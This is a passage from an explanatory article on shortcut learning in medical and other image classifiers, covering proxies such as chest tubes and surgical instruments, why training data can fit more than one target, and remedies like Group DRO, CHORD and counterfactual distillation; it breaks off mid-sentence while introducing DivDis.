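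Outlines are less helpful when the proxy lies in the same place as the target. In *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026) studied a network that marks where a surgeon removing the gallbladder by keyhole surgery can safely cut and where cutting is likely to injure the patient. They trained it on 1,843 images from a collection of 2,627, which came from 136 institutions and all had pixel-level labels. But experienced surgeons hold their instruments in the safe zone and point the light at it, so a network can match the labels quite well by marking the area around the instrument.

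To measure this, the researchers chose pairs of frames from 23 short video clips in which the instruments moved and little else changed. A network that ignored instruments would mark the same zones in both frames. They scored agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Clip averages ranged from 0.67 to 0.97, and the overall mean was 0.87. They then trained the network on images with two cut-out instruments pasted in at random positions, which raised the mean to 0.91 and the lowest clip average to 0.77. Pasting in black shapes with the same outlines made almost no difference, so covering part of the picture doesn't by itself explain the gain.

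Light had a similar effect. When the researchers simulated extra light inside the predicted safe zone, 5% of the pixels that the network had marked as dangerous changed to safe. Training with random lighting changes reduced this to 1.5%.

Agreement between frames doesn't prove that either answer is right, and these pairs had no correct labels to check against. Accuracy on the ordinary test images stayed about the same, as Protserov and colleagues expected, because those images contain the same correlations as the training data. The real test would be video from less experienced surgeons, which they have not yet tried.

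### One label for treated and untreated patients

Even a correct label in the right place can group cases that call for different actions. "Pneumothorax" covers both a patient whose lung collapsed an hour ago and a patient who has had a drain since yesterday. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for data with such unrecognised subgroups, and show that an average score can badly misrepresent performance on those subgroups.

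A radiologist reviewing a pneumothorax classifier's errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist's team then labelled every pneumothorax image in the test set by whether it showed a drain. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUROC was 0.87, which matched the published performance of this type of model. Anyone who saw only that figure would have expected the classifier to do much better on untreated patients than it did.

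The arithmetic explains why this happens. If every subgroup of positives is compared with the same negatives, the overall AUROC is the average of the subgroup values, weighted by their share of the positives. For Algorithm 1 in the table above, 0.75 × 0.767 + 0.25 × 0.601 gives the reported 0.726, up to rounding. A test set with more tubes would have given a higher score for the same algorithm. (The figures from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues don't fit this formula exactly. With drains in 80% of the positives it gives 0.91 instead of 0.87, so the three values probably don't rest on the same set of negatives.)

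Finer labels in the test set are enough to reveal the problem, and they cost far less than relabelling the training data, but it is hard to know which subgroups to label. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list plausible subgroups in advance, look for patterns in the mistakes, or use a clustering algorithm to group the images by the network's internal features. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so the algorithm had roughly separated images with drains from those without. On MURA it did not separate the known subgroups. Lists made in advance also miss some subgroups, and new treatments can make them out of date.

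No dataset can have a label for every difference between patients, and small subgroups give unreliable figures. In the data of Rueckel and colleagues, for example, only 9 of the 83 patients with a pneumothorax on both sides had no tube in their images. A reasonable rule is to give two kinds of case separate labels if someone would respond to them differently. By that rule, treated and untreated pneumothorax need separate labels, and so do a robot opening the wrong drawer and a robot opening nothing.

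### When the image can't show the target

A team at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, deliberately chose a target that its images didn't contain. It trained standard networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients ate refried beans or drank beer. The AUROC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. The X-rays, which numbered more than 25,000 according to Medical Economics (2024), came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the same collection that the pain study used.

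A knee X-ray does not show what a person eats or drinks, so a network that predicts diet from one must rely on proxies. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* mentions clinical site markers and differences between X-ray machines. If people at one clinic drink more beer than people at another, a network that recognises the clinic will predict beer drinking better than chance. Attempts to remove such cues had only marginal success, because the networks learned others that they had previously ignored. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. The researchers point out that these results show a network can learn such cues, but do not show that a network trained to find a disease uses them.

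The diet result makes the pain result harder to interpret. Radiologists can't tell from a knee image how much beer someone drinks, and their grades are a poor guide to pain, yet networks predicted both better than chance from the same collection of images. So neither experts' failure to see something in an image nor a network's success at predicting it proves whether it is there. The pain predictions deserve to be taken more seriously than the beer predictions because joint damage could plausibly both cause pain and appear in the image, and because the pain predictions held up at clinics that were absent from training.

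As a check, a designer can also train the same network on an absurd label, something the images can't contain. Its score gives a rough idea of how well the network can do using proxies alone. Failing to beat that score with the real label would be a bad sign. Beating it doesn't prove that the network has learned the real target, since the proxies may be more closely related to that target than to the absurd one.

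### When a tube is legitimate evidence

The tube is useful evidence for some purposes, such as estimating how many patients on a ward have a pneumothorax. In the data of Rueckel and colleagues, a tube was about six times as common among images with a one-sided pneumothorax as among those without one. If 10% of a hospital's X-rays show such a pneumothorax and tubes are distributed in the same way, seeing a tube raises the probability of one to about 40%, and seeing no tube lowers it to about 3%.

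The same evidence does harm in a system that decides which X-rays a radiologist should read first. Rueckel and colleagues found that images with a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) waited an average of an hour and a half for a report, so a better order could help. But a system that relies on tubes puts patients whose doctors already know about the collapse ahead of patients whose collapse nobody has noticed.

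A cue is usually a proxy for a particular decision if it would be absent had nobody discovered the condition yet, and if losing it should not change the answer while the condition stays the same. For a system that orders the reading queue by urgency of diagnosis, the mark "urgent" on a scan meets both tests. Kelly and colleagues list this mark among the cues that helped a hip fracture detector. It is real evidence, since a doctor was worried enough to write it, but the hospital already has that information.

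The position of an expert's surgical instrument is good evidence of where it is safe to cut, so software for indexing recordings of expert operations could reasonably use it. Software that guides a trainee can't rely on instrument position, because the area it marked as safe would move with the trainee's hand.

For the X-ray problem, it seems better to record the pneumothorax and the tube as separate labels than to use the single label "untreated pneumothorax". The hospital can then decide how to combine them for each use. The single label would make the tube proper evidence against a positive answer, so a system trained on it would learn to give a low score to patients who have a pneumothorax with a tube in place. In Rueckel and colleagues' data, 507 of the one-sided cases fit that description. Because a tube can block or slip, the patients given low scores would include some whose treatment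 was failing.

### Questions to settle before annotation starts

- What decision will the answer serve, and what will the person making it already know?
- What should annotators record in the conflict cases, and what should they do when the image doesn't settle the matter?
- Does the value come from the image, from a report about it or from something independent? If it is independent, which patients never get that test?
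- Do annotators make more mistakes when the proxy is absent?
- Is there any way for the target to affect the image? If only people's age, clinic or equipment connects the two, more data will not help.
- Can annotators mark the target's location, and is the likely proxy somewhere else? Which cases will be too small or too faint to mark?
- Which cases with the same label would lead to different actions, and does the test set contain enough of each to score them separately?

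## When the training data fit more than one target

Even correct labels can produce a tube detector when the training images fit two rules equally well. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Two explanations predict the same observations, so collecting more of those observations cannot show which explanation is right.

### The tie and its proof

Let (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) be the training examples, where each x is an image and each y its label. Let t be the rule that follows the target and p the rule that follows the proxy. If the two rules agree on every training image, then t(xᵢ) = p(xᵢ) for every i, and for any loss function ℓ,

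(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(t(xᵢ), yᵢ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(p(xᵢ), yᵢ),

because the two sums contain the same terms.

A better training method can't determine from such data alone which target was intended. Suppose two hospitals have the same set of X-rays, and one labels them for collapsed lungs while the other labels them for chest tubes. If every image with a collapsed lung also shows a tube, and vice versa, the two labeled datasets are identical. A training method that receives nothing else must then return the same classifier to both hospitals or, if it involves chance, return any given classifier with the same probability at each. That classifier gives only one answer for an X-ray of a collapsed lung without a tube, and the answer is wrong for one of the hospitals. A method that works well for the first hospital therefore relies on a built-in bias toward detecting collapsed lungs, and the same bias makes it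 fail at the second.

The preference can come from the network's design, its random starting values, a penalty on large parameters, or earlier training on other images. Machine-learning researchers call this preference inductive bias.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) make the same point in terms of a network's parameters. Each labelled image rules out the parameter settings that get it wrong. If colour and shape agree in every training image, settings that follow colour and settings that follow shape both remain. Only an image in which colour and shape conflict eliminates one of these groups.

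More data can still help if conflict cases are missing only by chance. Suppose one X-ray in 1,000 is a conflict case. A random sample of 1,000 X-rays has a 37% chance of containing none, while a random sample of 5,000 has a less than 1% chance. But if the collection method excludes conflict cases, even a million images will still fit more than one target.

### Fifty conflict cases in a thousand

Real datasets usually contain a few conflict cases. Take 1,000 correctly labelled images, half of them positive, and let the target and the proxy disagree on 50. Three rules are worth comparing:

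| Rule | Accuracy on the training images | Expected accuracy on new images from the same source | Accuracy on new conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the target | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follow the proxy | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Follow the proxy, with 50 memorised exceptions | 100% | 95% | 0% |

The proxy rule is now only slightly less accurate than the target rule. Guessing gets 50% of the answers right, the proxy gets 95%, and the target gets 100%. Cross-entropy loss gives the conflict cases somewhat more weight than accuracy does. A classifier that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. One that relies on the proxy does best by giving the proxy's answer a probability of 0.95, which lowers the loss to 0.20. The proxy alone therefore removes 71% of the loss, and the 50 conflict cases account for 0.15 of the remaining 0.20.

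The order in which a classifier learns the two cues also matters. Suppose a simple classifier computes a weighted sum of two inputs, one for the target and one for the proxy, each coded as +1 or −1, and training adjusts the weights. At the start, raising the target's weight lowers the average loss at a rate of 0.5 per unit, compared with 0.45 for the proxy's weight. If the classifier learns the proxy first and reaches the 0.95 level, the rate for the target drops to 0.095, about a fifth of its starting value, so training would still move the classifier towards the target, but slowly.

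A large network can also remove the remaining loss by memorising the 50 exceptions. This gives the third rule in the table, which again ties with the intended rule on the training images. A test set drawn at random from the same source would separate the two rules by only five percentage points, and a developer who sees 95% accuracy may well be satisfied.

### COVID-19 X-rays from two sources

During the first year of the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. They rebuilt a dataset of this kind, with 408 positive X-rays from an online collection of figures from scientific publications and other web pages.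 The negative X-rays came from a single American hospital and were part of the same collection that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used for pneumothorax.

The dataset contains no conflict cases, since it has no COVID-19 patients from the American hospital and no uninfected patients from the web collection. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicts the label perfectly. The source may even predict the label better than the target does, because an infected patient's lungs can look normal on an X-ray, and the loss would then be lower for a model that relies on the proxy.

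The researchers then tested their networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The networks had done well on new images from the original sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. DeGrave and his co-authors expected fewer misleading cues in the Spanish data because its positives and negatives came from the same region. But networks trained on that data also did well on images from their own sources and poorly on the first dataset. The Spanish negatives all came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the positives and negatives came from different periods.

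Other explanations for the drop fit the results less well. Simpler networks showed the same gap. The gap also persisted when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so the Spanish patients with normal-looking lungs were not the reason.

The cues included the "L" and "R" markers for the patient's left and right sides, arrows and other annotations on the published figures, image borders, and the patient's position. DeGrave and colleagues tested some of these directly. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image raised the predicted odds.

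The half of the networks' performance that remained in Spain may partly reflect cues other than disease, because the networks relied on patient position, and that cue carried over from one dataset to the other. Networks can also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and either could correlate with COVID-19 status in both. The paper concludes that only a minority of the performance comes from signs of COVID-19, which is a reasonable inference, but it did not measure the share.

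### Which cue a network learns

The proof shows that some built-in preference must decide a tie. To find out what that preference is, Scimeca and colleagues built training sets in which several cues predicted the label equally well. They took the idea from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which psychologists ask people to sort cards by a rule that changes without warning.

In their illustration, every training image in class 1 is small, every image in class 2 is a triangle, and every image in class 3 is blue. Each class also has its own value for the other two cues, so a network can classify every training image correctly using size, shape or colour alone. The researchers then show the network a small blue triangle. An answer of "1" means the network relies on size, "2" on shape and "3" on colour.

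One experiment used simple drawn objects that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation, with three classes. The researchers trained three very different kinds of network, ten times each from different random starting values. All three relied mainly on colour. On images where the cues conflicted, their accuracy was close to 100% when scored by colour. When scored by any other cue, two of the three kinds got about 33%, which is what a network using only colour would get by chance. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks used size instead.

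On photographs of faces sorted into two classes, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. No cue dominated as colour had, and the three together did not fully explain the networks' training-set performance, so there was probably a fourth, unlabelled cue. A network trained to sort faces by age could therefore end up sorting them by ethnicity if the two are correlated in its training data.

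Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by simplicity. They measured how large a network had to be to learn each cue with under 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even a network with 273,000 could not learn orientation to that level. Simple rules also correspond to more parameter settings, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple rule. Consistent with this, networks that followed shape, size or orientation drifted towards colour when the researchers disturbed their parameters strongly enough and retrained them on the tied data.

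In these experiments all the cues were equally good predictors. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, asked what happens when the easier cue is the worse predictor. They distinguish a cue's predictivity, the share of examples in which it gives the right label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. In artificial data, they fixed the predictivity of the intended cue at 90% and made the shortcut cue less predictive but stronger in the input. If the shortcut was available enough, networks relied on it more than on the better predictor, and deeper networks relied on it even more.

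They also derived a formula for a simplified case, a very wide network with two layers. Let a be the strength of a cue in the input and μ the distance of each class's average from the midpoint between the two classes, in standard deviations. The network is then more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 exactly when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂.

A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28, and 85% to μ = 1.04. Under this formula, the network relies more on the 85% cue once that cue's signal is about 24% stronger than the 90% cue's. The formula predicts only which cue the network favors, because the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the paper's sensitivity measure and may be tiny in practice. There is no difference in a purely linear network.

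In pictures, size is one source of availability. A standard image classifier trained on pictures of a circle and a square relied on the larger object, even when the smaller one was the better predictor. Classifiers were also tested on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and waterbirds against land or water backgrounds. The background influenced them more than it would have influenced an ideal statistical learner, even though the bird was 99% predictive of the label.

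Hermann and colleagues infer from this that the background is more available than the bird. This inference alone is nearly circular, because availability here just means whatever predictivity doesn't explain. But they also found that accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted improved when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took out the background's colour, as one would expect if availability were the cause.

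Hermann and colleagues' account fits the pneumothorax case, although they did not study X-rays. A chest tube is often a sharp, bright line, while the edge of a partly collapsed lung can be very faint. A model could therefore learn to rely on the tube rather than the lung edge, even though a fifth of the positive images don't contain a tube.

### When the random seed decides

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) had already named the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They contrast this with a structural conflict, in which the best possible score requires the proxy. One of their examples is the surgical ink that doctors leave around skin lesions they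 believe to be cancerous. The ink may carry information that the lesion's appearance doesn't, so a classifier that ignored it would lose accuracy. The COVID-19 data probably involve a structural conflict too.

To demonstrate underspecification, researchers trained 50 copies of one network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not predict which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

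Ten networks for detecting eye disease in retinal photographs differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their results varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from training than on the standard test set. In the colour experiments, the random starting values made little difference, probably because chance matters most when no rule is much simpler than the alternatives.

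### Do pretrained models already favour the target?

A good objection to this is that developers now rarely start from random parameters. They start from an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers and has already been trained on millions or even billions of images. If the encoder represents objects much as people do, a few labelled examples should be enough to pick out the intended concept. The proof doesn't rule this out, because earlier training on other images can supply a helpful preference.

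Some evidence supports the objection. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger network, pretrained on about 300 million images. It classified 55.5% of the pixelated images correctly, compared with 19.7% for the smaller network. On photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions, it got 52.0% right, compared with 25.9%. Part of this gain may be due to the network's size, but it is large and occurs on images where simple cues fail. The random seed still mattered, since the standard deviation between copies on the photographs of objects was 0.5 points, five times that on ordinary test images.

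The COVID-19 networks are evidence against the objection, since they learned the side markers even though DeGrave and colleagues had pretrained them on ImageNet. Hermann and colleagues also found the background effect in networks pretrained on ImageNet. A defender of the objection could reply that ImageNet is small by today's standards and contains ordinary photographs rather than X-rays.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 encoders, including CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to their captions. They looked for information that no human would use to recognise an object, such as how strongly the file had been compressed or which company made the camera. To find it, they trained a simple linear classifier on each encoder's output, leaving the encoder itself unchanged. For caption-trained encoders, the classifier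 identified which of six compression levels had been used with over 80% accuracy in the best cases. For the camera test, the researchers covered 95% of each picture so that the classifier couldn't guess the manufacturer from the subject of the photograph. With every caption-trained encoder, it still picked the right manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

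This information can also outweigh the content of the picture. The same team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject in a set of pictures. One encoder was nearly perfect when the rest of the set came from the same type of camera as the matching photograph, but it fell below 85% when the rest came from the same type as the query. In its errors, it ranked a different scene from a similar camera above the same scene from a different camera. Encoders trained without labels or captions were less affected.

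In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated where this sensitivity comes from. They suspected that the camera and file format are proxies for what an image shows in the pretraining data. In captioned web images, for example, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

To test the idea, they recompressed ImageNet with 22 different JPEG settings and randomly assigned one setting to each class. A chosen share of the images in each class received that class's setting, and the rest received a random one. They then trained a new network on each version. When the share was zero, the network's internal numbers contained almost no information about compression. As the share rose, they contained more information about compression, and also about resizing and the camera's manufacturer and aperture. Accuracy on the original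 test images fell when the correlation between setting and class was strong. Accuracy rose on test images recompressed by the same scheme as the training images, so an i.i.d. test would have made the shortcut look like an improvement.

A second experiment used captioned images. The researchers sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and selected three sets of 6.4 million images that differed in how strongly topic was associated with camera settings. The association was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and the middle value is the natural level. Networks trained on the set with the strongest association were the most easily distracted by the type of camera and the worst at recognising objects. This is slightly weaker evidence than the ImageNet experiment because the researchers selected images instead of assigning camera settings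 at random, so the three sets may differ in other ways.

For a network trained on the ordinary, unmodified ImageNet, the results were milder:

| What the linear classifier had to identify | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Level of compression (6 options) | 17% | 37.3% |
| Amount of resizing (3 options) | 33% | 63.4% |
| Camera manufacturer (9 options) | 11% | 23.8% |
| Aperture (17 options) | 6% | 11.9% |

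The network clearly encodes the information, but the harm to its accuracy was limited. Stojnić and colleagues compared two cases: in one, images of the right class shared the test image's compression level, and in the other, images of the wrong classes did. Object recognition accuracy differed by only 2.7 percentage points between the two, against a normal level of 78.2%. They describe this network as "only subtly affected". They also found that its later layers discard some of the camera information that its earlier layers pick up, and that suitable distortions of the training images reduce the effect further.

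These results support a limited version of the objection. An encoder trained on ordinary photographs mostly sorts them by what they show. But it also encodes information that people can't see, and in a later developer's data that information may predict the label perfectly. If all the positive X-rays came from one machine and all the negatives from another, such an encoder could make the machines easy to tell apart, and someone checking the images for side markers and arrows would find nothing wrong. Neither camera study tested this on medical images, and Stojnić and colleagues leave open how much the effect matters in later uses of the encoders.

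The objection is also weak because many proxies are themselves familiar human concepts. People recognise a chest tube at least as easily as a collapsed lung. They also recognise an upper drawer as easily as a middle one, and a robot's demonstrations can fit either as the target. Human-like concepts should help against proxies that people would find bizarre, such as the number of white pixels in a picture of the moon. But when the proxy and the intended target are both familiar, a model that represents them equally well still needs to learn which one the designers mean, and labels that fit both can't provide that information.

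## Adding information that separates target from proxy

When the training images fit both the target and the proxy, a developer has to add information that separates the two. This can be a label for the proxy, a guess at that label, new images, annotations marking what the classifier should ignore, or a person's answer about which of two rules the designers meant. These additions differ in how much work they take and how they fail.

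### Labels for the proxy as well as the target

Suppose annotators record the chest tube as well as the pneumothorax. Every X-ray then belongs to one of four groups: a collapsed lung with or without a tube, and no collapse with or without a tube. Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy in the group where it does worst:

WGA(f) = min_g Acc_g(f).

A tube detector that classifies 95% of a dataset correctly can have a worst-group accuracy of zero, because it misses every untreated patient. Average group accuracy, the mean of the group accuracies, is less strict but still weights every group equally, regardless of size.

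Both measures depend on how somebody has drawn the groups. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, trained a model to recognise emotions in speech recordings. Its worst-group accuracy was 62% when they grouped the recordings by emotion and the speaker's sex, but 53% when they grouped them by emotion and four bands of age. (Finer divisions also give smaller groups, whose scores vary more by chance.)

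Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) builds the worst group into training. Instead of the average loss over all images, it minimises the largest average loss over the groups,

max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where n_g is the number of training images in group g. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. A tube detector has a high loss on untreated patients, so training moves the classifier away from the tube. But if a large network memorises the few untreated patients, its loss is low in every group and the objective has nothing left to correct. Developers therefore combine Group DRO with a strong penalty on large parameters and stop training early.

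Group DRO and the simpler method of rebalancing both need a proxy label for every training and validation image. Rebalancing shows the network images from the rare groups often enough that the proxy no longer predicts the label.

Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, needs fewer labels. A network's last layer turns the features computed by the earlier layers into an answer. The developer keeps the earlier layers fixed and retrains only the last one, on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This works if the network already represents the collapsed lung but gives the tube too much weight.

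The balanced set should consist of images the network hasn't seen. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, took it from the training data so that every method used the same images. With eight images per group, the network usually classified every image correctly before retraining began, so almost no loss remained to change the last layer. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the set had 93 images per group and the network still misclassified some of them, average group accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.7%.

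None of these methods helps against a proxy that nobody has thought of, because nobody will have labelled it.

### Guessing the groups

Just Train Twice (JTT, 2021) uses a first model's mistakes in place of proxy labels. It trains a weak model, collects the training images that this model gets wrong, and trains a second model with more weight on those images. This assumes that the first model relies on the proxy, so its mistakes are mostly conflict cases.

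If the first model has memorised the conflict cases, it makes no mistakes on them, so JTT can't pick them out for extra weight. JTT can also give extra weight to mislabelled images. If 1,000 images include 50 conflict cases and 3% of all labels are wrong at random, a first model that follows the proxy exactly will disagree with the label on about 48 conflict cases and about 28 other images, all of them mislabelled. Over a third of the images that receive extra weight will then have wrong labels.

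Alternatively, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters images by heatmaps of what influenced the classifier, and a person decides which clusters reflect a proxy. Delzer and Bender used it to get nearly perfect groups on simple drawings where background brightness was the proxy. On portraits with a watermark that was usually bolder when the person was smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to one of the rare groups, but only 20% of them belonged there. When the target was blond hair and the proxy was gender, they got no usable groups because the images often clustered by background colour. The background may well have been a second, unplanned proxy, so clustering can find something useful while missing the proxy the researchers were looking for.

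Li and colleagues try to get better guesses by combining several networks. They reason that a division between ordinary images and conflict cases may be blurred in one network's features and clearer in another's. Their method, CHORD, starts from a classifier trained in the usual way:

1. For each of several pretrained encoders, and for the classifier itself, find the average features of every class. Mark an image as an outlier if it is closer to another class's average than to its own, as a waterbird photographed on land might be.
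2. Take each encoder's division back to the classifier's own features. Learn a rescaling of those features that draws both parts of a class towards their common midpoint.
3. Keep an outlier only if it was also an outlier in the classifier's own features and the rescaling returns it to its labelled class.
4. Retrain the last layer on equal numbers of kept outliers and ordinary images, using outliers more often if several encoders picked them out.

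The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent on Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the proxy is gender. Among methods without group labels, Evidential Alignment performs closest to CHORD. JTT, Group DRO and last-layer retraining are older methods included for reference.

| Method | Group labels used in | Waterbirds | CelebA | Mean, including two text datasets |
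|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Neither | 72.6 | 47.2 | 61.2 |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 77.4 |
| Evidential Alignment | Neither | 92.2 | 84.4 | 82.8 |
| CHORD | Neither | 93.1 | 89.1 | 84.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 81.5 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 82.0 |

On these benchmarks, good guesses at group labels now work about as well as the true labels. True labels still had an advantage on chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, where CHORD raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 71.4%, but Group DRO, which uses true labels, reached 74.5%. CHORD's average accuracy on the X-rays also fell from 89.8% to 81.6%, and a hospital would have to weigh that loss against the gain for the worst group.

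The extra encoders help, but less than the headline result suggests. On CelebA, the method reached 84.3% with the classifier's own features alone. When random divisions of the same size replaced the encoders' divisions, the result fell to 75.3%.

### New images in which only the proxy changes

A developer who knows the proxy can make cases where it conflicts with the target, for example by adding a tube to a healthy chest X-ray and keeping the label "no pneumothorax". Protserov and colleagues used the same method when they pasted surgical instruments into images.

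Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) works without anyone naming the proxy beforehand. An image generator alters a training image just enough to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether the target has changed. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label. For example, the generator might turn a "no pneumothorax" answer into "pneumothorax" by drawing in a tube. The expert sees that the lung is still healthy, so the classifier gets a new training image of a healthy lung with a tube.

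This can work even when the original data contain no conflict cases, but it takes a lot of expert time. Delzer and Bender made four altered versions of every training and validation image, so a dataset of 1,000 images would require about 4,000 judgements. The generator also has to produce realistic images of combinations that were rare or absent in its training data, and a poor image may change the target without the expert noticing.

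### Regions and concepts the classifier may not use

An annotator can instead mark the irrelevant part of an image. "Right for the Right Reasons" adds a penalty to the loss if the classifier's output is sensitive to the pixels there. Somebody has to mark the region in each image or write a rule that finds it. Like outlines of the target, these marks don't help if the proxy occupies the same pixels as the target, as a colour cast over the whole image does.

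Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) works on the network's features. The developer labels some images by whether they contain the proxy and computes the direction v in which the features of the two kinds differ. Both kinds must come from the same class, or v would partly describe the target. One version, P-ClArC, gives every image the same value along v, so that the last layers can't use it. Another, RR-ClArC, retrains the classifier with an additional loss of

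λ (∇ₐf(a) · v)²,

where a is the image's features, f(a) is the classifier's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when a small step in the direction of v leaves the output unchanged. Both versions assume that the proxy corresponds to a single direction that has little to do with the target. With only a few images of the rare group, the estimated direction may also contain part of the target.

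Feature disentanglement splits a model's features into two parts, z₁ for predicting the target and z₂ for predicting the proxy, and penalises statistical dependence between them. The method needs a proxy label for every training image. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared several such penalties on three tasks. The first was to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, with line thickness as the proxy. The second was to find fluid around the lungs on CheXpert X-rays, with the patient's sex as the proxy. The third was to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, on eye scans, with an artificial image filter as the proxy.

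Target and proxy agreed in 95% of the training images. In the hardest test they disagreed in 95%. The table gives the AUROC on that test and the training time for the X-rays:

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans | Minutes of training (X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 |
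| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 |
| Mutual information estimate | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 |

In adversarial training, a second classifier learns to predict the proxy from the network's features, while the network is trained to make this impossible. Distance correlation and mutual information both measure dependence between the features and the proxy, but estimating mutual information requires an additional network.

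On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did practically as well as the best methods. The difference was 0.01, much smaller than the variation between training runs. Distance correlation without rebalancing hardly improved on ordinary training. A developer who has proxy labels should therefore try rebalancing first. The penalties did remove more of the proxy from the features, however. A simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from z₁ with 67% accuracy after rebalancing alone, but with only 54% accuracy when distance correlation was added (chance is 50%).

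The benefit also depended on how closely target and proxy agreed in training. On the digits, no method gained much when agreement was 85% or lower. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points of AUROC.

### Comparing the remedies on small datasets

Delzer and Bender tested five remedies on data with very few conflict cases. They used the drawings, the watermarked portraits, the hair-colour portraits and tissue images from two hospitals with different colour casts, each in two versions of 1,000 images, as well as the follicle images. In every version except the follicles, the rarest group had eight training images and two validation images. All remedies started from the same already trained classifiers. The averages below are unweighted means over the nine datasets, in per cent:

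| Remedy | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Datasets where it had the best average group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 22.3 | – |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8 | 35.8 | 1 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 | 0 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 | 0 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 | 2 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 | 6 |

The ranking needs some caution because the "expert" for CFKD was a model trained on balanced data, so CFKD drew indirectly on many more conflict cases than the other remedies did. The other remedies had true group labels, but only for the few rare images in the dataset. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, and last-layer retraining normally has fresh images, so both were at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender have also both co-written earlier papers on CFKD. The results are good evidence that additional conflict cases are valuable when real ones are scarce,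 but they don't show that CFKD is the best use of a fixed amount of annotators' time.

CFKD also failed on one version of the tissue images. Its average group accuracy stayed at 75.4%, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers couldn't tell what had gone wrong. The altered images looked plausible to them, but they aren't pathologists.

Results were generally weaker with guessed groups than with true ones. On the watermarked portraits, where SpRAy had put many images in the wrong group, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy dropped from 68.7% with true groups to 57.0% with guessed ones.

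### Several classifiers and a question

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, accept that the labelled data are ambiguous. Their method, DivDis, learns several rules that fit the data and then asks a person which one is right. For the chest X-rays it would go as follows:

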